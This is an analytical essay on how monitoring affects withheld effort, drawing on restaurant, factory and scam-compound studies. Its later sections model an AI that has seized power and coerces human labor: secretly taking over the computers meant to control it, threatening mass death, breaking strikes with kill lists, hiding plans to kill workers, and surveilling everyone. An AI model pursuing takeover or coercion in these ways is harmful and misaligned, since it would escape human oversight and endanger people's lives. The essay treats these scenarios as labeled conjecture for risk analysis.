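A server in a restaurant can steal by taking a customer's cash and then canceling the sale in the computer. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee 2013) studied 392 American chain restaurants that installed software to detect such theft. The software gave managers a weekly list of the most blatant cases, with the servers' names. The supplier installed it region by region, on a schedule that apparently had nothing to do with how much theft a restaurant had, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had the software with those still waiting for it.

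Detected theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7 percent, which is more than 100 times the fall in detected theft. Either servers were selling more, or the software also stopped much theft that it could not detect. If a fall in undetected theft explains the whole increase, the restaurants served no more food and drink than before, and the owners received more of what customers paid.

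There is some evidence that servers did work harder. Credit card tips rose about 0.3 percentage points from 14.8 percent of the bill, which suggests better service. Servers earned much of their income from tips, so those who could no longer steal had a reason to sell more. At that tip rate, an extra $2,975 in weekly sales would bring the staff about $440 in tips.

Coerced workers rarely have a second source of income like this. If closer monitoring stops a prisoner from stealing bread, he can't replace it by working harder unless the camp rewards extra work with food. Otherwise, he may become hungrier and produce less.

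Most of the change in the restaurants came from the same servers behaving differently, although servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave. Pierce and colleagues, who published the study in 2015, also considered whether servers found the new system fairer and whether they believed managers were now watching everything they did.

Daniel Nagin and colleagues had earlier run an experiment in call centers whose staff asked people for donations. Callers could gain by reporting pledges that nobody had made, and the company checked some of their reports. According to Pierce and colleagues, a higher risk of an audit led some callers to make fewer false reports, but the experiment did not show what happened to their productivity. Similar audits in the Gulag could have made padded work reports more accurate without increasing output.

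### The factory behind a curtain

Managers at a mobile phone factory in southern China could see across production floors as long as several football fields. For *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) placed three students there as ordinary assembly workers to find out how people behaved when nobody in charge was looking. Almost no one at the factory knew who the students were.

The other workers soon taught the students faster ways to do their jobs and warned them not to use these when a manager or customer came near. In one job, the official procedure was to put a barcode label on each circuit board and later take the board out again to scan it. Workers instead scanned the labels while they were still on the roll. One student thought this made labeling at least four times as fast.

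Some lines also hid extra workers. A student counted 17 people at 13 stations meant for one worker each, and before an important visit, their colleagues sent the extra workers to a rest area. The whiteboard in front of one line showed output at exactly 100 percent of the target every hour. The student there suspected that a worker was adjusting the numbers.

These workers earned a flat rate for each shift, so they gained no money from working faster. They wanted to meet their targets without trouble. One operator complained that when managers raised a target, engineers and supervisors helped the line only until it reached the new target. Once they left, the operator said, the line needed extra people to keep up. Workers could have explained their methods to management, but a former operator said managers would ask for proof that the methods helped, which workers didn't have the data to provide.

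Managers' colored hats made the hiding easier, because workers could see them coming from far away.

Bernstein returned about ten months later to run an experiment. He had planned to make the work more visible, but when the factory hung a curtain between two lines, an operator remarked that the workers could be much more productive with curtains around the whole line. So he put curtains around two randomly chosen lines for five months. Each line had a day and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 in the open.

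The table gives the average number of defect-free devices per hour on each line.

| Lines | Before the curtains | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtained, day shift | 220 | 233 | +6% |
| Curtained, night shift | 212 | 247 | +17% |
| Open, day shift | 219 | 215 | −2% |
| Open, night shift | 219 | 221 | +1% |

The curtained lines gained about 25 devices an hour relative to the open lines, or 12 percent of their earlier output. Adjusting for lasting differences between individual lines lowers the estimate to 7 or 8 percent. Neither figure is precise, because only four crews worked behind curtains. Bernstein's most cautious calculation gives a gain of 21 devices an hour, or about 10 percent of earlier output, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 percent.

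People sometimes work harder because they know someone is studying them. That seems less likely to explain the gain here, because output rose even more among the night crews, who thought the curtains were for something the day crews were doing. But crews swapped between days and nights about once a month, so the night crews may still have felt singled out. Output per line would also overstate the gain per worker if the curtains helped lines hide more extra people.

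Operators credited the gain about equally to fixing small problems as they arose, trying new ideas and avoiding interruptions. Behind the curtain, they could move to a neighboring station when work piled up there. On an open line, one student had seen a bottleneck immediately draw managers' attention, and everyone then waited two hours for the right engineer to approve a solution.

The curtain only stopped managers from watching how people did the work. Engineers could still follow each line's output on their computers, and the line still had to meet its target. Before the curtain, closer watching by managers had caused workers to deliberately use slower methods, which meets the definition of withheld effort.

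### Electronic monitoring at work

Studies of single workplaces can give very different results, so Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples with a total of 23,461 people. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, and monitored workers were under more stress. An average effect close to zero could come from gains in some workplaces offsetting losses in others. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. It also found no gain in performance from monitoring that had no explicit purpose.

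The average also mixes monitoring that leads to punishment with monitoring that has no consequences. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, students had the job of identifying euro coins. Checking their work reduced mistakes only when the penalties were harsh, but it made the students considerably less punctual either way. A tenth of them stole coins, and monitoring did not change this.

The need for harsh penalties fits the compliance condition (q × F > c). The loss of punctuality fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument about tasks an employer doesn't measure, but it could also be a reaction to distrust.

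Some recent evidence is more favorable to monitoring. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China twice. They linked better performance both to monitoring meant to help people improve and to monitoring meant to prevent misconduct. Part of the link seemed to come from employees' confidence in their own abilities. But the study was not an experiment, so the link may exist only because well-run firms had both more monitoring and better workers.

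Under algorithmic management, software does part of a supervisor's job, such as assigning tasks, timing them and rating workers. Delivery companies and warehouses use it widely. The software can track thousands of workers at once, but only through what its sensors record, and workers learn what is recorded. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over claims that they had faked keyboard activity to look busy. Earlier, some Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago had hung phones in trees close to a pickup point so that the software would register them as nearby and offer them orders first.

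An employee who fakes typing may be doing no work at all. The drivers who put phones in trees still delivered the orders, so they mainly took work from other drivers rather than output from the employer. Neither case gives an estimate of how much effort people withhold under such software, and employers learn only about the people they catch.

### When watching helps

Monitoring should recover the most effort when the controller can count the output he wants and workers have few other ways to retaliate. A restaurant server's sales fit this description fairly well, because the computer already recorded them and customers rewarded good service. When work depends on judgment, the controller may see that someone is busy without knowing whether she is doing the job well.

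Close supervision failed in the phone factory because the workers knew better methods than the managers who enforced the rules. By Fenoaltea's distinction it should have suited assembly, which is simple, visible work. Whether close supervision raises output therefore also depends on how much the supervisor knows about the job. An overseer in a cotton field, who could weigh each person's basket and had seen the crop picked for years, was probably less likely to force a slower method on the pickers.

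Closer supervision can increase effort but leave output almost unchanged if it also makes workers return to less productive official methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew works at 80 percent of full effort and closer supervision raises this to 90 percent. Output would rise by 12.5 percent if nothing else changed. But if the crew also goes back to official methods that produce 10 percent less, its output would be 1.125 × 0.90, or about 1.01 times what it was before. The supervisor might overestimate the gain because he would see people working harder.

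A controller can avoid this loss by counting output and letting workers choose their methods, as the phone factory unintentionally did on the curtained lines. But he then has to set a quota, which creates the ratchet effect.

### People who cannot leave

All the workers in these studies earned wages and could quit. Coerced workers can face far harsher punishment, so the same increase in the chance of being caught should deter them more from slacking. They may also have been withholding more effort before monitoring increased. Both differences suggest that closer monitoring could recover more effort from them than from restaurant servers.

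Other differences point the opposite way. Free workers who hate being watched can leave, as some of the thieves in the restaurants did, while captives stay and may retaliate. Stress and lost rest also do more harm to people who are already underfed. Better monitoring could make punishments more accurate, but it can't make a starving worker strong enough to meet his norm.

The historical evidence is indirect. Chinese villagers hit clods of earth more often while the team leader was watching, though nobody measured the effect on the harvest. Toman's comparison of gangs with the task system doesn't isolate the effect of supervision, because gangs also divided the work differently and may have worked longer hours.

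Many modern prisoners have to work, and they live under constant surveillance, but guards mostly watch for violence, drugs and escapes rather than slow work. Prison surveillance is therefore a poor test of how much effort closer monitoring recovers. A useful study would follow output and defects in several prison workshops as they introduced closer monitoring of the work at different times, as the restaurants did with their software. It would also need to record food, illness and pay.

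The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are closer to the case of interest. Criminal groups there lure people with false job offers, hold them in guarded buildings and force them to defraud strangers online. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates of at least 120,000 people forced into this work in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. Survivors describe quotas for new contacts or money, bosses who read their chats, and beatings or electric shocks for those who miss their quotas.

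Captives forced to run scams have to send messages, which bosses can easily count, but they also have to persuade someone over weeks to trust a stranger with their savings. A captive can meet the message quota and still write badly on purpose. Doing so also protects the people he is supposed to defraud, so he may have a stronger reason to withhold effort than a prisoner digging a canal.

The money a captive brings in doesn't reveal his effort either, because success is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a captive who tries hard defrauds three people in an average year and one who makes half the effort defrauds 1.5. If successes come at random, the one who tries hard has a 47 percent chance of getting nothing in three months (e^−0.75), against 69 percent for the one who makes half the effort (e^−0.375). A boss who beats everyone with no success in that time will beat almost half of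 those who tried hard, and trying hard will lower a captive's risk of a beating by only 22 percentage points.

Survivors' accounts are good evidence of how the bosses treat people but not of how much the captives produce. They come from people who escaped or were freed, and someone who says he worked badly on purpose may also be trying to show that he was not a willing criminal. Some people in the compounds chose the job, which could allow a comparison with captives doing the same work under the same bosses. The comparison would require each person's working hours, messages and takings, and a record of who was free to leave. Phones and computers seized in police raids may contain some of this information.

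## What would change if the controller were an AI that could watch everyone?

An AI that could watch every worker would probably end most of the slow work that human overseers miss. It could also instruct unskilled people as they worked, which might raise their output more than closer watching would. But it would still have to feed them, and it could not make people work if they were prepared to be punished for refusing. In a simple model, workers who held back 30 percent of their effort would delay the AI's plans by about a fifth at first, and by much less once robots did most of the work.

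No such controller exists, so nearly all of this section is conjecture. Nobody knows whether an AI will ever seize power, or whether it would still need people if it did. The historical evidence shows only how people respond to overseers who see part of their work.

### Why an AI would need human hands

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, described AI-directed human labor on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He assumes that AI can already do the thinking in almost any job. Manual labor is then the scarcest resource, because the world makes only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. Most people use their hands for little of their working time. Even factory workers spend much of the day looking at things and deciding what to do. If physical motion is about a tenth of all work, as Shulman supposes, moving everyone into manual jobs would increase the supply of manual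 labor about tenfold.

These people would need no training. Each would wear a headset with a smartphone, and an AI would watch through the camera and tell the wearer how to move. Shulman thinks bringing workers everywhere up to the level of rich countries in this way could make them 5 or 10 times as productive, although this estimate leaves out the time it takes to build tools for them.

The workers' main job would be to turn car factories into robot factories. Shulman estimates that an industry the size of today's car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year. A billion 90-kilogram robots would weigh roughly as much as 60 million 1.5-tonne cars. He thinks robots would be doing more physical work than people in less than a year, and that their number would then double every few months.

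AI-directed human labor is also the first phase in Hadshar and Davidson's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, list the later phases as machines that can reproduce without people and then manufacturing with atomic precision. David Manheim objected that Hadshar and Davidson may underestimate the first phase by assuming that few workers are far better than average. If the best are many times better, an AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output much more. But some of the best workers are better because they are stronger or quicker with their hands, which an AI can't teach others through a headset.

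These workers could all be ordinary employees rather than slaves, because Shulman assumes in that part of the interview that people have so far kept control of AI. He discusses AI takeover with the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, in the second part, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*.

In what Shulman calls the central case, AI systems secretly take over the computers that are supposed to control them. People go on building robots because everything seems to be going well, and they discover the takeover only when their automated army stops obeying orders. Withheld effort would offer almost no protection against a takeover like this, because workers wouldn't know whom they were working for and would have no more reason to hold back than any other employees.

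Shulman's other scenarios involve an AI that acts openly before it has many robots. It might threaten to release a disease that would kill most people. It might also spare those who surrendered and offer technology to governments that supplied it with workers and buildings. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local allies made up most of the force that overthrew the Aztecs. Workers would then know whom they served, and many of their overseers might be human. Shulman points out that killing people on a large scale would leave the AI with fewer workers to build robots, unless it already had compact equipment that could rebuild industry without them.

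### How long the AI would need people

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. She calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could maintain and expand its own hardware after every human had died. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she considers this plausible within 5 to 10 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the journalist Timothy Lee, she thinks it more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

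They disagree partly about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, since factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. Robots have trouble picking things up without crushing them because they lack the human hand's many touch sensors. They also break down, and if an elbow motor wears out after a week, someone, possibly a human, has to repair it.

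Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, takes a view closer to Cotra's in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that robots have mainly lacked a competent mind to control them. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple metal hooks. He reports that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The manufacturer Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

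Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours of round-the-clock work, if it replaced a worker who cost $30 an hour. But the robot would have to match a person's speed and run for weeks without a serious breakdown, and Lee doubts that current designs are close to that.

Binder thinks the economy would need several years to double its output even if AI could do all human cognitive work today. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, and more people might work in factories during the boom. His figures imply that an AI that seized power at that point would depend on people for years, while Shulman's imply perhaps one year. An AI that gave people only the bare necessities could invest more than Binder's economy does and might stop depending on them sooner, but war and damaged supply chains would slow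 it down.

The number of people the AI needed would also fall. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces might one day be enough, and he thought the number would be closer to tens of millions. People have to be on site to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings, and a mine in Chile needs people nearby. If a thousand were enough, the AI might not have to force anyone, because it could probably find that many volunteers.

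### What perfect observation would recover

An AI could most directly reduce the losses from undetected slowness. Shulman argues that the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones are enough to monitor everyone, and that AI could supply the attention needed to follow the recordings. In the earlier example, full effort rated 3 on a worker's scale of harm, so an overseer who caught one slacker in five had to threaten a punishment worse than 15. An AI that caught every slacker would need only a punishment worse than 3, perhaps the loss of a free evening. It could also count output directly, so nobody could inflate the reports.

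Hidden capacity is harder to find, because a camera shows how fast someone works but not how fast she could. The AI could compare her with similar people, with her own past speed, or with her pulse. A slow pulse is a fairly good sign that someone hauling stone could haul more, but it reveals little about how much more an electrician could do. If a whole crew held back from the first day, the AI would have no faster record to compare them with. The ratchet effect could become worse, because the AI would keep a record of every fast hour. It would disappear only if the AI could estimate people's limits accurately even when they worked slowly.

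An AI could do without the foremen who protected slackers in Chinese villages and Soviet camps, since it would have no relatives in the crew and no use for bribes of cigarettes. But if it ruled through human allies, it would face a similar problem with them. A governor who had promised it 10,000 workers might send the weakest and keep the strongest for himself, and his officials might help him hide this. The AI would have to watch the governor too, which Shulman's cameras would presumably let it do.

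Work that depends on care and judgment would become easier to control if the AI gave step-by-step instructions. A mechanic normally decides which part has failed, and he can deliberately choose the wrong one. If the AI diagnoses the fault and tells him which bolts to undo, he has little left to do except follow instructions, and the camera shows whether he does. In Fenoaltea's terms, a care-intensive job has become mostly effort-intensive. A camera can't measure how tight a bolt is, but a wrench with a sensor can. Other details, such as how firmly someone presses a seal into place, would be hard to record.

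Strict instructions would help only if the AI knew the job better than the worker did, and the managers of the Chinese phone factory did not have that advantage. An AI could test methods itself, but it would miss tricks that workers did not share.

An AI that could watch everyone would still have to feed its workers. It could see which workers were too weak to do more and avoid punishing them pointlessly. It could also give extra food to the people whose output would rise most, which might mean letting the weakest starve.

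An AI that would soon need no human workers would still save very little food by underfeeding them. By Bliss and Stern's figures, cutting a moderately active man's food by 400 Calories a day for his last 100 days of work would save 40,000 Calories, or about 11 kilograms of rice. He would lose 8 kilograms, an eighth of his weight, and by the end he would probably be doing well under 80 percent of his normal work. An AI that could calculate this would underfeed him only if food was very scarce or replacement workers were plentiful.

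An AI might increase output most by training workers. In the earlier example of prisoners in the Ruhr mines, lack of training multiplied output by 0.55, hunger by 0.75 and withheld effort by about 0.78, which gives the observed 32 percent of a regular miner's output. The table shows how output would change if an AI could remove each cause, assuming that instruction raised the skill factor to 0.85.

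| Change | Relative productivity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Full effort | 0.41 |
| Enough food | 0.43 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.85 |

These factors are guesses, but they suggest that an AI could gain more by teaching such workers than by catching those who slack. It could also tolerate some slacking, since well-fed and well-taught prisoners who still withheld 22 percent of their effort would produce twice as much as the real prisoners did (0.85 × 0.78 = 0.66).

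People who openly refuse to work aren't hiding anything, so closer observation of their work adds nothing. Surveillance could still prevent a refusal from spreading. The French miners' strike of 1941 began at one pit and grew because strikers persuaded others to join. An AI that heard the first conversations could isolate the organizers within minutes. It would have more trouble with a refusal that nobody organized, such as thousands of people stopping work at once in response to a massacre.

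### Punishing people also costs labor

An AI that could tell who was slacking would still have to make them work. In an invented example, an AI checks 1,000 people every week, 100 of whom are withholding 30 percent of their effort. The check catches 95 percent of the slackers but also wrongly accuses 5 percent of everyone else. If the AI punishes everyone it accuses, it punishes 95 slackers and 45 honest workers.

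If each punishment injures someone so badly that they miss two days' work, the AI loses 280 worker-days, compared with only 180 lost to slacking in a six-day week (100 × 6 × 0.3). The punishments raise output only if they deter people. If the threat ended all slacking, the AI would still wrongly punish 50 people a week and lose 100 worker-days, so it would gain 80 worker-days out of 6,000, or 1.3 percent.

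An AI that almost always detected withheld effort could use punishments that don't injure workers, and so lose less of their labor. But these punishments wouldn't work on people who refuse to work whatever happens to them. The AI could imprison or kill those people, but it would lose their labor either way.

Refusing as a group gives each worker some protection. If an AI can spare 10 of its 1,000 workers, a person who refuses alone is certain to be punished. If 500 refuse and the AI picks 10 of them at random, each has a 2 percent chance of being punished.

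The AI might get around this by publishing a list of names and announcing that it will kill the first 10 people on the list who refuse to work. Those 10 then have good reason to go back to work, which puts the next 10 at risk, and so on down the list. In principle, the AI could break the whole strike by threatening only 10 people at a time, but in practice some would refuse out of anger or loyalty, and others would not believe that obeying would save them.

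Workers could reasonably doubt an AI's promise to treat them well because, as Shulman notes, they would have difficulty knowing whether it was true. A woman who expects to live another 40 years by obeying would lose those 40 years if she were killed for refusing. If she expects the AI to kill everyone in two years, once it has enough robots, she would lose only two. She might still obey to live those two years or to protect her children, but the threat of death would be much weaker. An AI that planned to kill its workers would therefore have a strong reason to hide the plan from them.

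### Would workers keep any leverage?

Shulman's case is strongest for armed resistance. When Patel pointed out that insurgents in Afghanistan and Vietnam had outlasted a far better armed United States, Shulman replied that the occupiers had worked under ethical, legal and reputational limits. An AI might have none, and it would know much more about each person. He also mentioned an idea from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which everyone wears a device that can kill them by remote control. Shulman thinks rebellion against an AI with this kind of control would fail.

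The same surveillance would make slow work risky, and if software did the watching, most guards could do other work.

An AI might also be able to tolerate slow work because it had so many workers. If everyone withheld 30 percent of their effort, it would need 43 percent more workers to get the same amount done (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). That would be easy if it could draw on ten times as many workers as before, as Shulman suggests.

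This argument is weakest for the period before the AI takes control. Shulman assumes that the AI already has military control of the territory and that the government has surrendered. Before then, it would probably depend most on people and have the least complete surveillance of them. Someone would have to make the deadly devices and fasten them to people, and most phones spend the day in pockets, where their cameras can't film what people are doing. Shulman acknowledges that an AI that had revealed itself early on would be vulnerable because of its supply chains and large, easily identified server farms.

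Skilled people could keep some leverage for longer. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. A technician who says she doesn't know the right setting may be withholding effort, but a camera can't show what she knows. Like the Gulag prisoners who hid their qualifications, she has little reason to reveal it.

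Cotra answers that chip companies could profit from automating this work, so they may train AI on it long before any takeover, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could also learn it from textbooks and by trial and error, doing the job badly at first. If either answer is right, the technicians' leverage would last for months or a few years. The technicians are also few enough that an AI could pay them generously, which might work better than threats.

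Lee doubts that people would put up with being directed through earpieces by an AI that ran their society, though he presents this partly as a hope. History gives little support for that hope, since millions of people worked for Nazi Germany under far worse conditions and nobody managed to organize a general refusal. Others might work willingly for pay. The online question *Would you take a job making humanoid robots for an AGI* asks readers whether they would accept or object. One reply predicts that people would keep the rare jobs that nobody had yet adapted for machines, because people would be cheaper.

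Unskilled workers would probably lose most of the leverage they get from working slowly, because the AI could detect slow work and use more workers to make up for any remaining lost output. A technician with knowledge that no machine yet has could still cause significant delays.

### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that human work makes up a share s of what limits how fast the AI can build its robots and factories. Machines, materials and energy make up the rest. If people withhold a fraction w of their effort, the pace falls from 1 to:

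(1 − s) + s × (1 − w) = 1 − s × w

The build-out therefore takes 1 / (1 − s × w) times as long. If s is 0.6 and w is 0.3, it takes 22 percent longer (1/0.82), which adds about five months to a two-year project. A w of 0.3 is slightly above the highest estimate for any of the historical systems. If closer monitoring reduced w to 0.1, the delay would shrink to 6 percent, or about six weeks.

The table shows how the delay changes as robots take over and s falls. The last column shows what happens if everyone refuses to work.

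| Human share of what limits the build-out, s | 10% of effort withheld | 30% withheld | Complete refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6% | 22% | 150% |
| 0.30 | 3% | 10% | 43% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |

In a real build-out, s would fall as the project went on. Suppose a project would take 24 months at full effort, with s at 0.6 for the first 12 months, 0.3 for the next six and 0.05 for the last six. If people withhold 30 percent of their effort throughout, the project takes 27.3 months. The first stage accounts for 2.6 of the 3.3 months of delay, so withholding effort early delays the project far more than withholding it late. Ajeya Cotra describes a much later stage at which humans would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal. At that stage s would be zero, and withholding effort would cause no delay.

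The formula assumes that machines can keep working while people work slowly. If the machines must wait for people to finish each step, and those steps take 60 percent of the time, the delay is 26 percent (0.4 + 0.6/0.7 = 1.26). If every robot needs a part that only people can make, and they are already making it as fast as the AI can use it, the delay is 43 percent. A complete refusal would then stop production, whereas under the formula production would take two and a half times as long.

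Binder's argument about leftover tasks shows that s can also rise again. If machines can do 19 tasks out of 20, people freed from those 19 can move to the last one, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. Until then, human effort barely limits production. If people withhold 30 percent of their effort, the shortage comes at 14-fold growth, which an economy that doubles every year reaches after 3.8 years instead of 4.3. Binder expects that someone would have found a way to automate the last task by then. If not, s would jump close to 1, and the people who did that task could limit all other production.

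The model also leaves out sabotage, workers who die or escape, and the resources the AI spends on watching people. It treats everyone's effort as equally useful, although one technician at a chip factory might delay the build-out more by withholding effort than a thousand people carrying boxes would. Nobody knows what s would be, so the 0.6 is an assumption. The true figure might be much lower from the start if the AI had more unskilled workers than it could use.

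*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could let a regime keep its goals and its power for millions of years or more. Compared with that, a delay of three or five extra months would matter only to the people who lived through it, unless someone could use the time to change the outcome. The delay could be decisive if some governments were still free and could destroy the AI's server farms, or if the technicians who kept those servers running could shut them down before robots replaced them.
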